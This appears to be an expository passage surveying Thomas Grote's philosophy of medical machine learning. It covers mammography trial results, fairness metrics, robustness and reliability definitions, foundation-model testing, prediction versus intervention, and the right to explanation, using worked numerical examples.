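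Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a much larger trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

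This trial addresses several of the 2021 concerns. It was large, the AI supported radiologists instead of competing with them, and it used two doctors as the comparison, which Genin and Grote had called a severe test. Interval cancers are also a more meaningful outcome than the number of suspicious spots in an image, because they include cancers that screening missed.

The surrogate problem remains, though. If the two groups were equally large, the published percentages would imply about 118 cancers in the AI group (95 found at screening and 23 afterwards) for every 100 in the ordinary group (74 at screening and 26 afterwards). So the radiologists with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only about 3 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining 18 may be dangerous cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm.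 Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one, so the sensitivity figure can't show how many there were of each. Only longer follow-up, ideally including deaths, could show how much the women benefited.

Radiologists also know when they are working with AI, so a John Henry effect is possible. And a result from Sweden doesn't show how the system would perform in a country with older equipment, or how years of using it would affect radiologists' own skill.

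### Where unfairness comes from

A trial that reports only average accuracy can hide the fact that a model works well for some patients and badly for others. In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling distinguish three notions of bias. In the formal sense, a model is biased if it is less accurate for patients with some property than for patients without it. The substantive notion adds an explanation, which may be that the training data included too few such patients, that doctors treated them worse in the past, or that the developers chose a target that puts them at a disadvantage. The normative notion concerns whether the bias is wrong. For example, a model that does worse for golfers is flawed, but it isn't unjust in the way that a model that does worse for women is.

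The third kind of cause made a well-known American program unfair. The program used patients' healthcare costs to predict how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care. At the same risk score, they were considerably sicker than white patients. A lack of data is easier to fix in principle, but collecting more from a minority puts its members' privacy at greater risk.

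Fairness metrics detect bias only in the formal sense, and they conflict with one another. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, discuss equal false negative rates, which amount to equal sensitivity, along with equal false positive rates and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires a positive result to be equally trustworthy in each group. The share of positive results that are correct is

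sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags, and p is the share of the group that has the disease. The retinal model that flags 90 per cent of diseased patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones is right in only half of its positive results when a tenth of the patients are ill. In a group where a fifth are ill, it would be right in 69 per cent of them. Unless the disease is equally common in both groups or the model is perfect, someone has to choose which metric matters more.

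In the first paper, Grote and Keeling favour "error ratio parity", which they take from Deborah Hellman. They interpret it as requiring a balance of the harms of missed cases and false alarms across groups, even if the error rates differ. They admit that one could satisfy a purely formal standard like this by making the better-off group worse off.

### Judging the doctor's decision

The second paper starts from a study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale developed in the 1960s from a white British population. In the United States, Black patients and poorer patients report more pain than others, and the grades explain little of the difference. Pierson's team trained a model to predict patients' pain reports from X-rays of a more diverse group, a fifth of whom were Black. The model's predictions explained much more of the difference,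 and using them could make more Black patients eligible for surgery.

Pierson's team warned that the model might be biased, possibly against white men. Grote and Keeling admit that this is speculation but assume, for the sake of argument, that the model is more accurate for Black patients. They call such a model an affirmative algorithm and argue that a hospital may use it if the doctors' final decisions are fair.

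Their defence rests almost entirely on this distinction between the model's output and the final decision. In their view, a patient has a complaint about fairness only to the extent that the final decision is unfair, because that decision is what affects her health. They don't argue that disadvantaged patients should get better diagnoses to make up for past neglect.

In an invented example, two groups each have 100 sick patients. The model finds 90 in the disadvantaged group and 80 in the other, so it fails equal sensitivity. Doctors using the model find 85 in each group, because they wrongly dismiss some of its correct findings in the disadvantaged group and catch some cases it misses in the other. Their final decisions meet equal sensitivity, so by this metric the hospital may use the model. But the decisions are equal partly because the doctors miss five more disadvantaged patients than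 the model would have missed alone, and it is strange to count that as making them fairer.

Grote and Keeling use a different example. A doctor is right for 70 per cent of Black patients and 90 per cent of white patients, and the model's accuracies are the reverse. They say that averaging the two pain scores would give 80 per cent accuracy for both groups, but that doesn't follow, because the accuracy of an average depends on whether the doctor and model make the same mistakes. They prefer that the doctor defer to the model when she is unsure and the model's confidence score is high, which they expect to be right about 90 per cent of the time for both groups. This depends on well-calibrated confidence scores, and Grote had stressed in 2020 that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident.

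The hospital could also reach 90 per cent accuracy for both groups by having the model diagnose Black patients and the doctor diagnose white patients. Grote and Keeling reject this because patients might find it degrading and because it would give the doctor no reason to examine her prejudices. So they don't think equal accuracy is enough to make a way of treating people acceptable.

### If doctors simply follow the model

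If the doctors in the invented example accept every output, they find 90 patients in one group and 80 in the other, so the final decisions are as unequal as the model's. Grote and Keeling accept this, so their defence holds only where doctors correct the model in the right direction. The research on overreliance and underreliance gives little reason to assume they will.

People can even add bias when they correct a program's predictions. In an online experiment on criminal justice, participants who saw a program's risk scores tended to raise them for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in medicine but thought the same could happen there.

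As safeguards, they propose that a hospital state what the model is for and have evidence that it serves that purpose. If the extra knee pain comes from stress or heavy work, for example, more surgery will do harm. The hospital should also watch for gradual changes in use, such as leaving more Black patients to the model to save money. It should consider effects beyond accuracy, involve the patients concerned and test the whole arrangement, possibly in a randomised trial alongside qualitative research.

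Grote and Keeling conclude that an unfair model is tolerable only if the final decisions are fair. This rule also seems too strict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors alone find 60 of 100 sick patients in the disadvantaged group and 80 of 100 in the other. With the model, they find 80 and 85. Both groups benefit and the gap shrinks from 20 patients to 5, but the final decisions still fail equal sensitivity, so the model would not be tolerable under the rule. It would be better to ask whether the model improves on the decisions doctors make now, which a trial can answer if it reports results for each group.

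### Fair for what purpose?

In *Fairness as adequacy* (2024), Grote offers what his subtitle calls a sociotechnical view of model evaluation. Adequacy is a familiar idea in the philosophy of science. *Model Evaluation* (2022) explains the adequacy-for-purpose view, which holds that people should assess a model by its fitness for a particular purpose. For example, a map of the London Underground is good for changing trains but bad for estimating a walk.

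By this standard, a model's fairness depends on whether it is fit for a certain job in a certain clinic, rather than on a single statistical condition that holds everywhere. The model that finds 90 patients in one group and 80 in the other may be adequate for prompting doctors to take a second look, but inadequate for deciding by itself who sees a specialist. Its sensitivity in each group is still important evidence.

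Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, challenge the priority that Grote and Keeling give to final decisions. They argue that predictive models must meet a standard of "predictive justice", separate from the justice of the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it. On this view, the engineers in the invented example still bear some responsibility for the model's unfairness, even after the doctors have evened out the results.

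Grote and Keeling reply in their first paper that when a doctor makes the final decision, the fairness of the model's output has only instrumental importance, and a bias is morally uninteresting if the doctor knows its extent and properly allows for it. This is convincing for a hospital that has measured its own decisions, but less so for a developer who sells one model to hundreds of hospitals and can't know what the doctors in each will do with it. The developer does control how well the model works for each group, and it seems right to hold them to a standard for that.

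*Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* argues for judging how a system develops over time instead of comparing it with an ideal end state. A hospital would have to keep measuring its decisions, because doctors who find 85 patients in each group this year may trust the model more next year and drift towards 90 in one group and 80 in the other.

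## What is his current research about?

Grote's recent work is mostly about when people can rely on a machine learning model and how much of the ethics of medical AI depends on the answer. In *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* (2024), he argues that philosophers should begin with the epistemology because so much of the ethics depends on it.

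### Epistemology before ethics

Grote describes machine learning models in healthcare as "cognitive interventions", because they support the decisions of doctors and patients. The models are opaque and have reliability problems, and doctor and model each have information the other lacks, so it is hard to know what to infer from an output. Grote thinks many of the ethical problems bioethicists discuss arise from this difficulty, so the best way to make progress is to find the epistemic problem behind each one and set norms for dealing with it. He applies this method to trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness.

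*Shaking up the dogma*, a draft paper by Grote and Buchholz, explains how it works for responsibility. Grote would address who is to blame for a wrong diagnosis by setting norms for how doctors combine their judgement with the model's output and resolve conflicts between the two, so that they keep their epistemic authority. In the retinal case, a hospital might require a second examination whenever the ophthalmologist's diagnosis differs from the model's. This would prevent some errors and give her a clear standard to meet. But if she met it and the patient still went blind, someone would have to decide whether the hospital or the company owed the patient compensation, which is a moral and legal question.

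In other cases, the ethical question seems to come first. Suppose the retinal model scores each photograph, and the clinic has to decide how high a score should lead to a referral. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. With a low threshold, the model finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 180 healthy patients. With a high threshold, it finds 85 and wrongly flags 45. The clinic knows these figures, but it still has to decide whether finding ten more cases is worth 135 unnecessary examinations.

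Grote could reply that the clinic can't weigh these harms until it has the figures, so the epistemic work comes first. But the clinic needs some view of what matters before it can decide which figures to collect. If it measured only overall accuracy, the high threshold would look better, at 94 per cent against 81.5, because accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally. So the clinic has to make an ethical judgement before it measures anything and another afterwards.

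*From ethics to epistemology and back again* makes a related criticism of much of the literature on medical AI. It argues that many authors examine how epistemic problems lead to ethical ones but neglect how ethics should influence the way people evaluate a model. The threshold case supports this criticism. Grote's claim is more plausible as advice about where to look for solutions than as a rule about which question always comes first. He and Buchholz concede that some cases may have no epistemic solution.

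### Do accuracy and interpretability conflict?

Grote and Buchholz defend the priority of epistemology using the example of the supposed trade-off between accurate and interpretable models. Many philosophers think that only moral or social values can settle this trade-off, since either choice can harm people. Under Grote and Buchholz's definition, a trade-off exists only if nobody can fully achieve both aims at once and the choice is hard because each option is better in some respect.

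The first condition fails when a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin built an equally accurate model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes. A court could use this interpretable model without losing accuracy.

The second condition fails when one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment. Grote and Buchholz think accuracy clearly matters more here, because nobody is close to understanding the mechanisms of protein folding anyway. This is less convincing than the COMPAS case, because accuracy matters more only if researchers have already put prediction ahead of understanding. That may not be a moral choice,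 but researchers would still have to make it with a better model.

Medical images are even harder because simple models do best with data in tables, where each column means something to a person, whereas an image consists of pixels. Grote and Buchholz therefore turn to hybrids, such as the mammogram model Grote had already recommended. But a hospital that chooses a hybrid may still have to decide how many extra errors it would accept in exchange for a model its doctors can understand.

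### A definition of robustness

Retinal models often have to work with cameras that didn't take their training photographs. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a general way to describe what it means for a model to cope with such a change. Besides the target, which should stay stable, and the modifier, which changes, their definition includes a domain, which is the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable change in the target. In slightly simplified notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

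d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance and d measures the distance between the target's original state and its state after someone sets the modifier to m.

Suppose the retinal model grades 92 per cent of photographs correctly with the old camera and 88 per cent with a new one. If the domain contains only the new camera, the model's accuracy is robust at a tolerance of five percentage points, because it falls by four, but not at a tolerance of three. If the clinic adds a third camera to the domain and accuracy with that one is 85 per cent, the model's accuracy is no longer robust at five points, because it falls by seven.

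The "do" in the formula means that the definition is about cause and effect. If the new camera arrives at the same time as a group of older patients, the fall in accuracy may be due to the patients. To find out whether the model is robust to the camera, the clinic needs to know what would happen if it changed only the camera. It could photograph the same patients with both cameras.

The choice of target matters because accuracy can hide a large fall in sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that with the old camera the model misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 70 healthy patients. Its accuracy is 92 per cent. With the new camera it misses 50 and still wrongly flags 70. Accuracy is 88 per cent, within the tolerance, but sensitivity has fallen from 90 per cent to 50. The definition can handle this if the clinic chooses sensitivity as the target, but it doesn't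 require that choice. Machine learning researchers also have doubts about accuracy as a measure. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the usual practice of judging robustness by task performance as lacking a theoretical justification.

The definition also covers changes that have little to do with equipment. A disease can change, as when the dry cough and loss of smell typical of Covid-19 in 2020 became less common with later variants. Attackers can alter an image of a mole in ways that no person would notice but that make a model classify it as cancer with high confidence. A model's own predictions can also change which patients it is used on. If a hospital uses a model to decide which Covid patients to treat first, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, and the remaining patients will then differ from those in the model's training data.

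Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from generalisation, which in its standard sense means doing well on new data of the same kind as the training data. A model needs to generalise before it makes sense to ask whether it is robust. They also distinguish robustness from low uncertainty. Suppose the model is 91 per cent accurate with the camera used in nine out of ten clinics, and 70 per cent accurate with the camera used in the tenth. Its expected accuracy is about 89 per cent, three points below the original 92. But it isn't robust across both cameras at a tolerance of five points, because robustness depends on the worst case in the domain.

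### What makes a model reliable?

Robustness is one part of reliability. In *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask when a model's performance during development justifies relying on it later. They begin with statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from data will perform on new data.

Suppose the developers have finished the retinal model and test it on N new photographs, drawn at random from the same population as the training data. The share it gets right is probably close to its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that the paper mentions, gives a limit on how often the two will be far apart:

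P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 photographs, the chance of a difference of five points or more is at most about 1.4 per cent. With 100 photographs, the formula gives an upper limit above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

This guarantee holds only if the developers didn't use the test photographs to choose the model. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score will probably be too high, because it partly reflects luck. Strictly speaking, they can use a test set only once. They also have a limited supply of photographs, and any they keep for testing can't help train a better model.

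The developers could instead look at how well the model fits its training data, but this is informative only if they chose the model from a limited range of possible rules. A complicated curve can change a lot when one data point shifts, and may fit accidents in the data, while a straight line hardly moves. Deep neural networks are flexible enough to fit pure noise, so a good fit is little evidence that they will do well on new data. There is still no widely accepted theory of why they often do.

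Even a proper test shows only how a model performs on data of the same kind as the test data. For a new camera or a different group of patients, researchers have to find out by experiment whether the model is robust. Whether an accurate prediction leads to a good decision also depends on how the doctor weighs it against her other evidence. Grote and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has the technical tools or the concepts to give clean guarantees of reliability. But a hospital can do quite well without a general guarantee if it tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs of its own patients, taken with its own camera. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to those patients for as long as conditions stay the same.

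The paper also objects to computational reliabilism, the view that Durán and Jongsma defend. Two of their indicators of reliability are a record of successful use and the judgement of experts. Both presuppose a field with settled standards for using a model's output, but machine learning can unsettle such standards. People disagree, for instance, about how far judges should rely on a program's estimate of risk. So computational reliabilism may take for granted the standards it is supposed to help establish. This objection is stronger against new diagnostic models than against a program for calculating chemotherapy doses, where hospital staff largely agree on what a correct result is.

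### Why foundation models are harder to test

Grote, Freiesleben and Berens took up this problem in *Foundation Models in Healthcare Require Rethinking Reliability* (2024). Developers commonly train foundation models on the entire internet, without a clear data source, as Grote and Buchholz explain in their draft. If such a model answers a medical question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or memorised it. Hoeffding's inequality is useful only if the test cases are new to the model, and often nobody can check that they are.

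Foundation models also have no clear limits on what people can use them for. An accuracy figure always refers to some range of cases, but a model that grades photographs, summarises records and answers patients' questions has no single range. Grote and colleagues add that it becomes unclear which data count as different from the training data, and therefore what a robustness test should vary. They note that researchers have started to give these models exam-style questions, which shifts attention from predictive accuracy to reasoning. However, a good exam result is limited evidence because the models can make up facts that sound credible.

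A hospital can avoid some of these problems by choosing one task and testing the model on photographs taken after its training ended. The model can't have memorised those, so the ordinary guarantee applies to that task. But doctors can easily use the same model for untested tasks, which they can't do with a program that only grades retinas.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A reliable prediction may still be a poor guide to action. Suppose a health authority has 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 200 miss their appointments. Ten per cent of those 200 lose their sight, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A model that uses missed appointments will predict blindness quite well, and the authority may conclude that it should pay for transport to the clinic.

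But suppose that attendance has no effect on whether patients lose their sight. Of the 200 patients who miss appointments, 100 do so because they are severely ill, and severely ill patients have an 18 per cent risk of losing their sight. Everyone else has a 2 per cent risk. These figures produce the same pattern, in which 20 of the 200 patients who miss appointments lose their sight, as do 16 of the 800 who attend. If transport brought everyone to the clinic, 36 patients would still go blind. The model would also get worse, because it could no longer use missed appointments to identify the patients at high risk.

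Grote and Broadbent's *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (2022) deals with causal inference and predicting the outcomes of public health interventions. It discusses the problem that the usual prediction models estimate the probability of an outcome given that something is the case, P(Y | X = x), while a health authority needs the probability of the outcome if someone makes it the case, P(Y | do(X = x)). Grote and Buchholz call this the "prediction-intervention gap" in the title of a forthcoming chapter.

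*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes machine learning as excellent at prediction from large and complex data but still weak at estimating parameters, such as the size of an effect. It recommends causal methods that may help, such as double machine learning, which uses prediction models to adjust for other differences between patients before estimating an effect. This would help the health authority only if someone had recorded how ill the patients were. Otherwise, the authority could offer transport to a random half of the patients and compare the two groups' results.

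In social science, even the predictions are often poor. According to PhilPeople, Buchholz and Grote compared two case studies from social science with one from natural science in *Predicting and explaining with machine learning models* (2023). They wanted to explain why machine learning has led to breakthroughs in the natural sciences while well-known attempts to predict the course of people's lives have largely failed by traditional standards. Part of the answer may be that some natural sciences have unusually uniform data. Freiesleben and Grote mention structural biology, which has large and highly standardised datasets. People may also change their behaviour in response to a prediction, but this can't explain why predictions fail when those people never hear about them.

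Grote and Buchholz also discuss work on fairness by Sebastian Zezulka and Genin, who argue that an authority using predictions to allocate social goods should estimate how each possible policy would affect people. A model can satisfy a fairness metric while the policy built on it leaves disadvantaged people worse off.

### Mental disorders

Genin, Grote and Thomas Wolfers turned to psychiatry in *Computational Psychiatry and the Evolving Concept of a Mental Disorder* (2024). Psychiatry is difficult for machine learning because most diagnoses rest on symptoms and behaviour, and there is usually no physical test, comparable to examining the retina, to check whether the model was right. A model that learns from existing diagnoses will reproduce their boundaries. If researchers instead use a model to group patients by patterns in brain scans, they may find a group that matches no existing diagnosis.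 They would then have to decide whether these patients share a disorder, which the model's accuracy couldn't settle.

### Explanations, bioethics and regulation

In June 2026, Grote still listed four works as forthcoming on his website and mentioned no project begun in Nuremberg. The four include the chapter with Buchholz and "A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation", written with Norbert Paulo for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

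Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they do, because they need explanations to look after their own interests in hierarchical institutions that they haven't freely chosen to deal with. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, they don't. According to Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, the EU's Court of Justice has found that data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also contains a right to explanation.

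A minimalist account presumably accepts the right but limits what it requires. That would fit Grote's earlier view that patients need general information about a model, not an explanation of every output. Suppose a clinic refuses to refer a patient because her score is below the threshold. If she knows the threshold and that blurred photographs lower the score, she can ask for a new photograph without needing an explanation of the model's millions of internal numbers.

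Another forthcoming chapter is about how AI ethics differs from bioethics. Grote gave part of an answer in his 2024 paper on epistemology and ethics, where he pointed out that ethicists of machine learning study complex statistical models that make predictions, rather than agents who act for reasons. A patient can ask a paternalistic doctor why she withheld a treatment, but a model that ranks treatments by survival has no motive, so an ethicist has to examine the developers' choice of what it should predict. The contrast has limits, since bioethicists also study drugs and screening programmes, which don't act for reasons either. The remaining work is "Medical Artificial Intelligence", a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Medicine*, which Broadbent is editing.

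Freiesleben and Grote hoped that their definition of robustness would also help in debates about regulating machine learning, and they acknowledged funding from the Carl Zeiss Foundation's certification project. They think every audit of a model should check how its performance holds up when conditions change. A regulator could use their definition to approve a retinal model for a list of cameras, provided its sensitivity doesn't fall by more than a stated amount with any of them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan say that the acceptable loss depends on how costly errors are, so the regulator would have to make an ethical judgement before testing began.

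Grote's publication list contains no title on advanced AI or the loss of human control over it, although he wrote a 2020 chapter with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci on "the problem of control" in algorithmic decision-making.
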